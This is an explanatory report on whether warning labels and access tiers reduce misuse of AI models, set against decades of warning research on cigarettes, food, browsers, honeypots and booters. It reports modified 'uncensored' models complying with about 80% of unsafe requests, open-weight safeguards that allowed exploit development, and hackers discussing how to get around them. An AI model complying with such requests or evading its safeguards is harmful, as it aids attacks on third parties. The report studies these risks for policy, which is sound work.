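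Sokhansanj's total is closer to the number of downloads of models advertised as uncensored, although his keywords included "roleplay", which also describes harmless entertainment. He counted 43.1 million downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Uncensored models were a small part of a site with more than 2 million models.

The label is usually accurate. When Sokhansanj gave 50 mostly unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models, they complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for five unmodified models. In an earlier version of his paper, the figure for the modified models was 74%, so the exact rate is uncertain. Lin and colleagues found a similar contrast in their sample, with 69% for modified models and 23% for unmodified ones.

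Few of these models have a formal warning. Lin and colleagues found the "Not For All Audiences" mark on 1,916 of the 11,598 models they studied, or 16.5%. They treated the mark as evidence of moderation by Hugging Face, though uploaders can also add it themselves. The site's moderators relied largely on user reports, which may explain why so many models had no mark.

Improving the warning on an original model would have little effect on its copies. 10a Labs found that uploaders had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, mostly to make it run on ordinary computers. One account that had published 936 copies later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but versions of them survived elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other sites.

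Three accounts had made 52% of the copies, so a hosting site could affect much of the supply by dealing with a few uploaders. But other people could replace them, and a site can't remove files that users have already downloaded. The figures from 10a Labs are approximate because GPT-5 classified the models and nobody checked the results by hand.

### Deterrent or search term

People who distribute these models advertise them as "uncensored". One account in the 10a Labs study chose which models to repackage by looking for words like this in their names and descriptions. A commercial AI service sold uncensored models as named products. Two of the three research teams also found their models largely by searching for such words, and anyone else can do the same.

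Malicious users seem to read the descriptions too. In 85% of the malicious services that Lin and colleagues examined, the developers had chosen a model whose stated functions closely matched the service. The researchers also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings, some of which advised newcomers on which models to use. The listings mentioned a total of 61 uncensored models.

The label clearly works as a search term, whether or not people also find forbidden things attractive. But removing it might not reduce misuse much, because forum users could recommend a model under any name. The label may also deter some people. A programmer who wants a chatbot for a school website has good reason to avoid a model marked "uncensored", and without the label she might install it by mistake.

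Download counts can't show whether a warning label prevents more harm than it causes. If a label drives away 300 careless users and attracts 400 malicious ones, the count rises by 100. It would also rise by 100 if the label drove away 300 malicious users and attracted 400 curious ones, but the effect on harm would be very different.

Download counts do not show how many people use a model. Sokhansanj explains that a user who runs a model on a new rented computer may have to download it again, so one person can account for many downloads. One download can also supply a service with thousands of users. Hugging Face gave no count for 9.7% of the repositories in his study, and its figures leave out copies that people get from other sites.

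What people do after the download is even harder to observe, because the models can run offline, as the public radio station WYSU (2026) reports. The station also describes an April 2026 demonstration of models without guardrails for members of the US Congress. People can download such models from Hugging Face and GitHub, a popular site for sharing code, although one of the members, Andy Ogles, said they were available on a kind of black market.

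10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Most people who download a model never publish an application, so these figures don't show what share of all users are malicious.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the supply of uncensored models surged, and 10a Labs links it to easier installation. If convenience matters this much, even a simple login might stop some casual users, unless they could find an ungated copy just as easily.

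### How far open-weight models lag behind

An access tier for a closed model prevents less harm once an open-weight model can do the same work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index it used, which combines results from many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

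The July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

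On longer attacks, GLM-5.2 was further behind. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion, finding GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber skills and to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in overall ability. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits, so a user might not need an uncensored version.

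Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August, after training it specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. These scores suggest that the lag had almost disappeared.

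In October, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on its index of cyber skills, which is independent of the company and broader than a single test. Counting back from August, that puts GLM-5.3 at roughly the level the best closed models had reached in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the real lag would be nearly eight. The post also mentions that private tests could overstate the gap, because outside companies sometimes host open-weight models in a degraded form, which would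 lower their scores.

Landolt and colleagues calculated a head start of up to 24 weeks for defenders with Mythos Preview. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by about 17 to 30 weeks, so a comparable open-weight model could appear before the head start ended or shortly after. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its estimate also covers only cyber skills, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

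### The dispute over open release

Z.ai gave only vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 for a two-week evaluation, then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website. The licence lets anyone use the model and does not prohibit misuse. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are close to the best available.

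OpenAI competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this argument. AISI, which sells no models, also describes the release of highly cyber-capable weights as a persistent and irreversible risk. Toh and Jain add that safety tests of the original model reveal little about later modified versions, which nobody has to test before use.

AISI also gives several reasons for open release. A hospital or law firm could run a model on its own computers without sending confidential data to an AI company. Users can adapt the model to their work, and the developer can't later change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, requires access to the weights. Toh and Jain mention further benefits, such as independent audits, better support for neglected languages and less dependence on a few companies.

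Defenders and attackers can use the same model. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that the software company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for cybersecurity work close to the level of the best closed models. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards. Neither statement shows how much the model changed the number of successful attacks.

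In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government prepare to monitor the risks and act if they grew. The conclusion was reasonable at the time, but it predates GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so it can't settle what governments should do about models with similar capabilities.

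A single country would struggle to enforce restrictions. Of the uncensored repositories that 10a Labs found, 38% were built on models from Chinese developers, as were 43% to 55% of the new ones in each quarter from spring 2025. American rules on publishing weights would not cover these models, and Chinese rules would not cover most of the others.

Much of the disagreement is about what a new release adds. A developer can publish weights later but can't take them back, which favours waiting when a model is far ahead of anything people can download and defenders need time to prepare. The case for waiting is much weaker once a similar model is available.

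## Experiments on whether warnings change consumers' behaviour

Experiments can separate the people a label deters from those it attracts, which download counts can't do. Researchers randomly assign people to get the same product with or without a warning, then compare what the two groups do. They have studied warnings for more than forty years, mostly on cigarettes, chemicals and alcohol, and more recently on sugary drinks and in web browsers.

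### From noticing a warning to acting on it

The warning on a bottle of strong drain cleaner can protect a user only if she notices it, keeps her attention on it long enough to read it, understands and remembers it, believes it, and cares enough to put on gloves. These steps come from the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, which the warnings researcher Wogalter developed. *Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011) describes the model, which also covers who issues the warning, how it reaches people and what else competes for their attention.

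Some people drop out at each step from noticing a warning to acting on it, and these losses compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would use a cleaning product without gloves if its label didn't warn them to wear some. If 80% notice the warning, 75% of those read it, 90% of the readers understand it, 70% of those believe it and 40% of the believers act on it, about 151 people put on gloves. The other 85% still go without, even though four of the five percentages are 70% or higher.

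A brighter label that everyone noticed would raise the total only to 189. Raising the last percentage from 40% to 60% instead would bring it to 227, but that percentage depends on how much trouble the gloves are and how much people fear a burn, and a label designer can do little about either.

Andrews, drawing on earlier work by Stewart and Martin, writes that people may pay no attention to a warning because it is irrelevant to them, they already know the information, something distracts them, or they have seen the warning too often. With an open-weight AI model, a programmer may not see the warning at all, because they can download the weights with a script and never open the page that carries it.

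### What the pooled results show

In a 1997 meta-analysis, Cox and colleagues combined the results of 15 studies of product warnings. Warnings generally made people behave more safely, although Andrews notes that they had the opposite effect in a few studies. In 2004, Argo and Main extended this work to 39 papers and judged warnings by five measures: attention, comprehension, recall, judgement (for example, how dangerous people think the product is) and behaviour. Conspicuous labels did better, but Argo and Main had too few studies to tell which features made the difference.

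Purmehdi (2016), in *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives*, applied the same five measures to 243 results from 66 papers, more than three times as many results as Argo and Main had. He and three colleagues published this work in a journal as *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017). The table gives the average results as correlations, where 0 means the warning made no difference and 1 means a perfect relationship. It separates labels that explain how to use a product safely, such as an instruction to wear goggles, from labels that urge people to use less of a product or stop using it.

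| What researchers measured | Labels about safe use | Labels urging people to cut down or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .35 | .32 |
| Comprehension | .29 | .37 |
| Recall | .32 | .31 |
| Judgement | .21 | .22 |
| Behaviour | .39 | .18 |

The big difference is in behaviour. If two groups were the same size, only one had a label, and half of all the people followed the advice, a correlation of .18 would mean that about 59% of the group with the label followed it, compared with 41% of the other group. A correlation of .39 would mean roughly 70% and 30%.

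The falling numbers in the right-hand column fit the C-HIP model, but they are weaker support for it than they look. When Purmehdi pooled both kinds of label, the decline from one step to the next was not statistically significant. The rows also draw on different sets of studies, so they don't follow one group of people from noticing a warning to acting on it. Purmehdi's "behaviour" includes intentions as well as actions, such as smokers' estimates of how likely they are to quit, so the effect on actions alone may well be smaller than .18.

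Results also varied widely between individual studies. Across both kinds of label, Purmehdi estimated that a single study of behaviour might plausibly find an effect anywhere from −.30, a clear backfire, to .88. An average from this literature is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of any particular new label.

Purmehdi offers three explanations for the success of safe-use labels. The danger is usually immediate, like a chemical burn, while a smoker might get cancer only decades later. The advice lets people keep using the product, but more safely. And the label doesn't make them feel bad about themselves for using it. He suggests rewriting other warnings in the same style, so that the label on a sugary drink might show how much running it takes to burn off the calories. This might help, but cigarettes also differ from drain cleaner in being addictive.

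Better design helped modestly. More noticeable text and label shapes had correlations of about .2 with a warning's success. Pictures that were merely eye-catching had almost no effect (.03), while frightening ones had a correlation of .23. The largest correlation, .49, was for warnings that people also encountered away from the product, such as in advertisements, but it comes from only six results with 622 participants.

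Purmehdi found that warnings worked about as well in field experiments as in the laboratory, although he had expected them to do worse in the field. The correlation was .31 in field experiments and .32 in laboratory experiments with a no-warning group, but only .14 in surveys. His averages combine many products and many measures of success. Studies of single products make it easier to see where warnings affect what people do less than what they say.

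### Cigarette packs

More than 120 countries require cigarette packs to carry pictures of the damage smoking does. By April 2013, researchers had published 37 experiments comparing such pictures with text-only warnings, with a total of 33,613 participants. The pictures held attention longer, provoked stronger emotions and strengthened intentions to quit, though they also made people more resentful of being told what to do. In nearly all of these experiments, participants saw the warnings in a single session and answered questions straight afterwards, so the results provide little evidence about the effect on smoking itself.

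In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina to have either picture warnings or the usual text warnings on their own cigarette packs for four weeks. During the trial, 40% of the picture group tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings and Smoking Behavior* (2016). At the end of the trial, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for at least seven days, compared with 3.8% of the text group, according to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer (2016).

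Pictures therefore led to about six more attempts to quit per 100 smokers, and about two more people who stopped for at least a week. Among a million smokers, that would be roughly 19,000 people, a large benefit for the cost of printing. But four weeks is a short time, and many of those people would presumably start smoking again. The trial also compared two kinds of warning, so it can't show how much either would achieve compared with no warning.

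The pictures don't seem to work mainly by teaching smokers facts. *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Some Risk Appraisals But Not Risk Beliefs* (Noar, Rohde and colleagues, 2020), a later meta-analysis, found no gain in beliefs about the risks of smoking. In Brewer's trial, smokers whose packs carried pictures reported more negative emotions, thought more about the harm and talked more about quitting. Most of them probably knew before the trial that smoking was dangerous.

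A longer trial with a more resistant group had less encouraging results. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports on 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, they bought their cigarettes from a study website and got ordinary American packs, packs without branding, or packs with Australian warning pictures, one of which showed a foot with gangrene. The researchers texted them questions about their smoking and, at the end, tested saliva from many of them for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine.

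The smokers whose packs carried warning pictures thought more about quitting and liked their cigarettes less than those with ordinary packs, but they didn't smoke measurably less. Consumption fell by about two cigarettes a day in both groups, and saliva tests showed no difference between them. By the end of the experiment, 5.5% of the smokers with pictures and 4.7% of those with ordinary packs had gone 30 days without a cigarette.

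This trial is good evidence that people can change how they think about smoking without changing their smoking, but much weaker evidence that pictures don't help people quit, because each of these two groups had fewer than 120 people. The result is compatible with pictures cutting the odds of quitting to a third or almost quadrupling them, a range that easily includes the effect in Brewer's trial. Many participants also bought some of their cigarettes elsewhere, in packs without the pictures.

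*Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors* describes a more recent trial that included a group with no warnings. The researchers randomly assigned 1,029 adults who smoked small cigars, all from an online panel, to see graphic warnings, text warnings or no warnings. After three weeks, about 40% of the graphic-warning group reported an attempt to quit, compared with about 30% of each of the other two groups. The text warnings didn't increase intentions to quit either. If this result is typical, a short written notice on a familiar product may have no measurable effect, and most labels on AI models are short written notices.

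The effect of warnings is harder to isolate in whole countries because governments often introduce them together with other measures, such as higher taxes. Strong and colleagues mention a Canadian study that linked the introduction of graphic warnings to less smoking and an analysis of 60 countries that found no such link, but neither result is conclusive.

### Sugary drinks, snacks and alcohol

*Sugary drink warnings* (Grummon and Hall, 2020) combined 23 experiments on how these warnings affect consumers, with 16,241 participants in total. Warnings raised negative emotions by 0.69 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another) and thoughts about health by 0.65. They reduced hypothetical purchases by 0.32, but what people actually bought or drank by only 0.17.

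An effect of 0.17 is small but not trivial. It would mean that about 57% of the people who saw no warning bought more than the average person who saw one, compared with 50% if warnings had no effect. The gap between 0.32 and 0.17 suggests that if a developer asked people in an online survey whether a label would stop them from using a model, the answers might overstate the real effect by half or more, even if everyone answered honestly.

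Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2020) reviewed 14 randomised studies of health warnings on food and drink in *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption of food*. They could pool nine of the studies, with 12,635 participants. People were 26% less likely to choose a product if it carried a health warning. Warnings with pictures reduced choices by 35% and text warnings by 21%, though the difference could be due to chance.

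Warning labels reduced the share of people choosing a labelled product by 30% in online studies, where people chose from pictures, and by only 10% in laboratory studies with real products. The laboratory figure was compatible with no effect. If half of all shoppers normally chose a sugary drink, a warning would lower that share to 35% based on the online studies, or 45% based on the laboratory studies. The exact gap is uncertain because Clarke and colleagues decided on this comparison after seeing the results, and only three of the pooled studies took place in laboratories. They rated the certainty of the overall evidence as low, partly because they found no experiments in real shops or bars. Every study measured the outcome soon after people had seen the label once.

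The evidence from real shops isn't randomised. *Point-of-sale sugar-sweetened beverage warning posters v. control posters were associated with reductions* describes a study of posters about sugar content in Guatemalan school stores. Pupils bought less sugary drink where the posters hung than at a control school, with about five grams less sugar per purchase. They didn't rate the drinks as any less healthy, though they remembered the sugar content better. Perhaps the posters reminded them, when they were buying, of something they already believed. But there was only one control school, so other differences between the schools might explain the result.

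The same paper cites an evaluation of Chile's food labelling law, in which the volume of sugary drinks people bought fell by 23.7% after the law took effect. This drop is larger than the laboratory results would suggest, but the law covers advertising as well as labels. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two, or rule out the effects of other changes in the same years.

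Zlatevska, Barton and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Through Food Labelling Effects*, analysed 93 results from meta-analyses of nutrition labels. The effects varied with the type of label, where it appeared, and whether it aimed to discourage unhealthy food or promote healthy food, so it is hard to say how well labels work in general. Steering people towards a safer product is a different task from steering them away from a dangerous one, and a developer can use labels for both.

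### Warnings that interrupt people

Most product labels are easy to ignore because people can use the product without looking at them. A web browser can cover the page with a warning until the user decides whether to go back or continue. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million of these warnings, shown to Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox users during ordinary browsing. This is much closer to real life than the food experiments, in which participants made hypothetical choices between drinks.

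Firefox users continued past a tenth of their browser's warnings about malicious software and phishing sites, and Chrome users continued past a quarter. SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is private and leads to the right site, had less effect. Firefox users continued past a third of them and Chrome users past 70%, as Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* reports.

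The type of danger probably explains part of this difference. An SSL warning may result from a harmless mistake by the site's owner, so people who ignore it are often right to. The difference between browsers may partly reflect their users rather than their warnings, since people choose their own browsers and Firefox users may be more careful.

Google later produced better evidence by changing Chrome's own warning. Its designers used visual cues to make the safe choice more prominent than the risky one, an approach they called opinionated design. Users could still continue past the warning. In a field experiment, the new design raised the share of users who followed the advice by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google introduced it in Chrome 37, that share rose from 37% to 62%.

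This is far more than most printed labels achieve. One reason is that an interruption almost guarantees the first step of the C-HIP model, because the user has to respond to the warning. Another is that turning back is easy, while a smoker who heeds a label has to fight an addiction. These studies also don't isolate the effect of interrupting people, since nobody in them got the same browser warning as a small note in the corner of the screen.

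Safety measures can also differ in how much they interrupt people. Andrews recounts Wilkie's example of a national park with dangerous landslides, which could put up a sign, print leaflets with statistics, make hikers sign a release and wait before setting out, or close the trail. A label on an AI model is like the sign, and an access tier is like closing the trail to everyone without a permit.

Developers could use more of the intermediate options. For instance, before a permissive variant attacks a server, the software could show the server's address and ask who authorised the test. This might help a careless tester notice that she had typed the wrong address, but a criminal would enter a false name and continue.

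Most disclaimers in AI products don't interrupt the user. A chatbot may show the same line below the text box, saying that it can make mistakes, whether the user asks about a recipe or a drug dose. Such a line could make people trust the chatbot less, check its answers more or use it less, and the San Diego trial is a reason not to take one of these effects as proof of another. For example, a programmer can agree that chatbots make mistakes and still paste a chatbot's code into a live system without checking it.

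Less trust in a model isn't always better. If 95 of every 100 answers are correct, a user who discards them all loses 19 correct answers for every wrong one she avoids. Warnings should get people to check the answers that matter, but a notice that never changes doesn't help them identify those answers.

### Warnings people see again and again

A warning may stop working after people have seen it many times, because they pay less attention to it. This is called habituation. Andrews writes that it is especially likely when a warning is wrong or exaggerated, or when people ignore it and nothing bad happens straight away. Akhawe and Felt recommend limiting the number of alerts that browser users see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

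Evidence from product labels does not clearly show whether repeated exposure makes warnings more or less effective. Purmehdi found a correlation of .12 between how often people saw a warning and how well it worked, which was not statistically different from zero. He notes that researchers have mostly studied either very low or very high exposure. If repetition helps at first and then does harm, these studies could miss the point where the effect reverses.

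He also checked whether labels had become less effective as they grew more common, and found no significant decline over the decades his studies cover. This is mildly reassuring about society as a whole, but it doesn't show that any one person stays attentive to labels, because each experiment recruited new people and usually showed them a new label.

Brewer's trial followed the same smokers from week to week. Both groups thought somewhat less about the harms of smoking over time, as habituation would predict, but their intentions to quit grew stronger and they more often went without a cigarette they wanted. People may no longer need to think about a warning once it has changed their plans. Another possible explanation is that taking part in a trial with weekly questions about smoking pushed both groups towards quitting.

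The frequency of false alarms deserves more attention than the total number of warnings. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 switched to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Someone who opens ten sessions a day would therefore see the resulting message less than once every two days on average, rarely enough for it to stay noticeable. But a security researcher's work would trigger it much more often, and mostly for legitimate requests. She would soon learn to treat the message as a nuisance, and a verified account would help her more than an improved message.

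Habituation matters less when the software enforces the safeguard, as Fable's does, than when a warning on an open-weight model is the only protection.

### When the warning protects someone else

Warnings on cigarettes, drinks and websites mainly protect the people who read them. A smoker who believes the label has a reason to quit, and someone who heeds a browser warning about a fake bank site avoids losing money. A label on an AI model that writes exploits mainly protects other people, so believing it gives a user who wants to break into their computers no reason to stop.

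The 26% reduction in Clarke's review is therefore not a sound estimate of how many malicious people a hazard label would deter. In the food studies, people chose between a product with a warning and healthier alternatives. Someone who switched from cola to water did what the designers hoped, but an attacker who switches to an equally good substitute is no less dangerous.

Public health campaigns also benefit from reaching large numbers of people, which may not be true of controls on dangerous AI models. Two extra people per 100 is a worthwhile gain when millions smoke and each does roughly similar harm. If ten people were seriously trying to use a model for a major attack, the same effect would probably stop none of them. A label could discourage thousands of curious users and look successful in an experiment with ordinary volunteers, yet leave nearly all of the serious danger.

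Warnings about alcohol in pregnancy are a closer comparison for hazardous AI models, because they protect someone other than the drinker. Andrews reports that six months after a warning label appeared on alcohol in the United States, pregnant women who were light drinkers drank slightly less. So a warning can change behaviour for another person's sake. But most pregnant women care a great deal about the baby, and the light drinkers were already at lower risk. Andrews also notes that frequent drinkers find alcohol warnings less believable than other people.

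The consumer evidence applies best to careless users of AI models, who could lose a job or face prosecution over a mistake. A developer could write them a safe-use label, the type with the stronger record in Purmehdi's analysis. For example, "This model will attack any server you name, so check that you have the owner's permission" gives a careless tester an easy precaution that still lets her finish her work, whereas "Dangerous model" gives her a rating but no advice.

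## Field studies of warnings aimed at people who intend harm

A warning can influence even someone who intends harm if it persuades him that he is committing a crime or may be caught. Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, distinguish absolute deterrence, in which the offender gives up the crime, from restrictive deterrence, in which he still commits it but changes how he does so, perhaps by striking less often or hiding his tracks better. Restrictive deterrence can reduce the damage, but it can also just make an offender harder to catch.

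### Intruders already inside a computer

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up decoy computers, known as honeypots, for hackers to break into. They randomly set each computer to show intruders either a warning banner or no banner. They recorded 1,058 break-ins on 86 computers in their first experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in their second.

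The banner made break-ins significantly shorter, but it did not make them less frequent or make intruders leave at once. When intruders broke in repeatedly, the effect was weaker on computers with high bandwidth (capacity to send and receive data), which are presumably worth more to them. A shorter break-in can be just as harmful, since an intruder may need only a few minutes to copy a file or install a program.

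Later experiments measured what intruders did once inside a system. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) tested a surveillance message in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*. According to Howell and colleagues, the message made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits and during later visits. Maimon and his co-authors also tested a banner in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, that banner had no significant effect on whether intruders moved around the system or changed file permissions.

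The banner's wording may matter. Jones (2014) used 295 decoy computers at a Chinese university, where intruders saw a moral appeal, a legal threat, a vague threat or no banner. According to Howell and colleagues' summary, the moral appeal deterred intruders, while both threats led them to type more commands.

Howell and colleagues then used the same data to test whether a threat makes intruders more cautious. A worried intruder might begin with a command that shows who else is logged in. About 61% of the intruders who saw no banner began with such a command, compared with 56% of those who saw the moral appeal and 62% of those who saw either threat. These differences were not statistically significant. Of 36 comparisons with the no-banner group, only one was significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

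We can learn little from this about whether banners stop people, because the analysis left out the 1,070 break-ins, of 1,548, in which the intruder typed nothing. Of the remaining break-ins, 81 were in the moral appeal group and between 130 and 135 were in each of the other three groups. If the four groups started out about equal in size, the moral appeal would have stopped roughly two in five of the intruders who would otherwise have typed something, and the analysis excluded them. Howell and colleagues recognise this problem, and add that some intruders on a Chinese network may not have been able to read the banners.

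Everyone in these experiments had already broken in when the warning banner appeared. In Jones's experiment, a decoy let an intruder in only after 150 to 200 password guesses. Banners seem to change what some intruders do next, but an access tier has to stop people much earlier.

### People looking for illegal images

Warnings work better on people who haven't yet acted. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) describes a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The 528 participants were men aged 18 to 32 who had tried to reach the site. One group went straight to the landing page. Another first saw a text warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and a third saw the same warning with an animation.

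Of the men who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the text and 38% of those who also saw the animation. So 40 in every 100 men turned back without a warning, and the text deterred about 17 more. The further five-point drop with the animation could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

This is a large effect for a few lines of text. In the formula for surviving harm, it would make *a*, the ratio of attempts with a label to attempts without one, about 0.72. But that figure would be far too optimistic for determined attackers. The men had put almost no effort into reaching the site and lost little by leaving it. The trial counted clicks on an entry button, which many of the men might have pressed out of curiosity without uploading an image. It also didn't track them on other websites.

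CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that reviews research on crime prevention, rates such warnings "Effective" based on this trial and an earlier one. *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reports the earlier trial, which randomly assigned 419 people to five conditions as they tried to reach a decoy site for "barely legal" pornography. The researchers used this type of pornography as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material, which they couldn't ethically or legally offer.

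A study of real searches produced less clear-cut results. From February 2021, people in the UK who searched the pornography site Pornhub for terms associated with child sexual abuse saw a warning that such material is illegal. The warning referred them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service for people worried about their own behaviour. In March 2022, the site added a chatbot called reThink, which gave prewritten answers and referred people to the same service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, by the University of Tasmania's Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), examined the results up to August 2023.

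The share of searches that triggered the warning was 0.101% in July 2021, before the chatbot, and 0.080% in July 2022, a fall of about a fifth. In July 2023, the site switched the chatbot off for about a month, and the share was 0.088%. If the share had been falling for other reasons, it should have been lower in July 2023 than in July 2022, so the higher figure is some evidence that the chatbot helped. But the site had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the preceding months. When the chatbot came back in August, the share was not significantly different from its level before the chatbot existed, though Scanlan and colleagues had less than a month of data for that comparison.

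The evaluation can't measure the original warning's effect because the search data begin five months after it appeared. Scanlan and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from individual browsing sessions. Of the roughly 2.18 million sessions that triggered a warning over a year, 82% triggered only one, and the researchers call these the "desist" group.

That name is too strong, because the group also includes people who typed an ambiguous term by accident and people who would have searched only once anyway. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that others may have concluded that Pornhub didn't have what they wanted and looked elsewhere. They also counted sessions rather than people, so one person with two devices could appear as two users who had each stopped. The warnings seemed to make no difference in the 5,637 sessions that triggered eight or more of them. In those sessions, the proportion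 of searches that triggered a warning was no lower at the end than at the start.

Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and produced 1,656 requests for information, about one per 1,700 appearances. It led to 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and at least 68 calls or chats, from 46 people. Reaching those 46 could be very valuable if they were seeking help for a sexual interest in children, but some callers were panicking because they believed a single warning meant they would go to jail, and others wanted the helpline to remove the warning so that they could carry on.

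The response also faded, most noticeably after the first three months. People may have grown used to the message, or those most willing to seek help may have done so early, leaving a less willing audience. Scanlan and colleagues suggest changing the warning's appearance from time to time.

### Buyers of denial-of-service attacks

A "booter" is a website that knocks other people offline for a fee, typically $10 to $20 a month. It floods the victim's connection with traffic, which is called a denial-of-service attack. Many customers are young people who play online games, and many victims seem to be other players.

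From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The advertisements warned that these attacks are illegal. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared the number of attacks on British and American targets, using data from decoy machines that attackers had unknowingly recruited. They scaled both series to start at 100 in June 2016 and fitted a straight line to each period. The table gives the slopes.

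| Targets | During 2017 | During the campaign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| US | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |

Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. If the British trend had changed by the same amount as the American one, its slope would have been 4.7 instead of −0.1. Attacks also kept rising in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland until police shut down a large booter in April. Attacks in the UK began to grow again in August, a couple of months after the advertisements stopped.

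This is impressive for a warning, but it is one campaign in one country, and nobody assigned the advertisements at random. A British court sentenced a teenager connected to a well-known booter on 19 December, just before the campaign began. Collier and colleagues link that sentence to a 20% drop in UK attacks, but the drop lasted only three weeks, so it can't explain why attacks stayed flat for six months. They had to infer the attackers' country from the victims' locations, on the reasonable assumption that gamers mostly attack people in their own country. They also caution that an unknown event could have caused the change.

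The researchers think the advertisements kept new customers out but did little to change existing ones. People in the booter community commonly told each other that buying attacks was more or less legal and did little harm. A teenager who had heard only this learned something new from the advertisement while looking for a seller. Most smokers, by contrast, already know the information in cigarette warnings.

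Removing the service had a larger immediate effect. In December 2018, the FBI arrested three booter operators and seized 15 web addresses, and worldwide attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. Closing a hacking forum's section for booter advertisements reduced attacks by about 30% for 13 weeks. These figures aren't directly comparable with the change in the UK trend, but they suggest that restrictions and warnings affect different people. A takedown affects regular customers, at least until they find another booter, while a warning advertisement reaches people who haven't bought anything yet.

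The National Crime Agency (NCA) launched another Google ad campaign in December 2024, alongside an international operation that seized 27 booter platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure* reports that the FBI and the NCA drew on research by Collier and colleagues, but also raises the question of who should hold the police accountable for such targeted messages.

### When warnings attract people

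Some people want a thing more because they have been told not to have it. Psychologists explain this as reactance. People resent losing a freedom they thought they had, and wanting or taking the forbidden thing is a way to assert that freedom. The theory predicts a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which a warning makes a product more attractive. The rival prediction is a "tainted fruit" effect, in which the warning makes the product seem worse.

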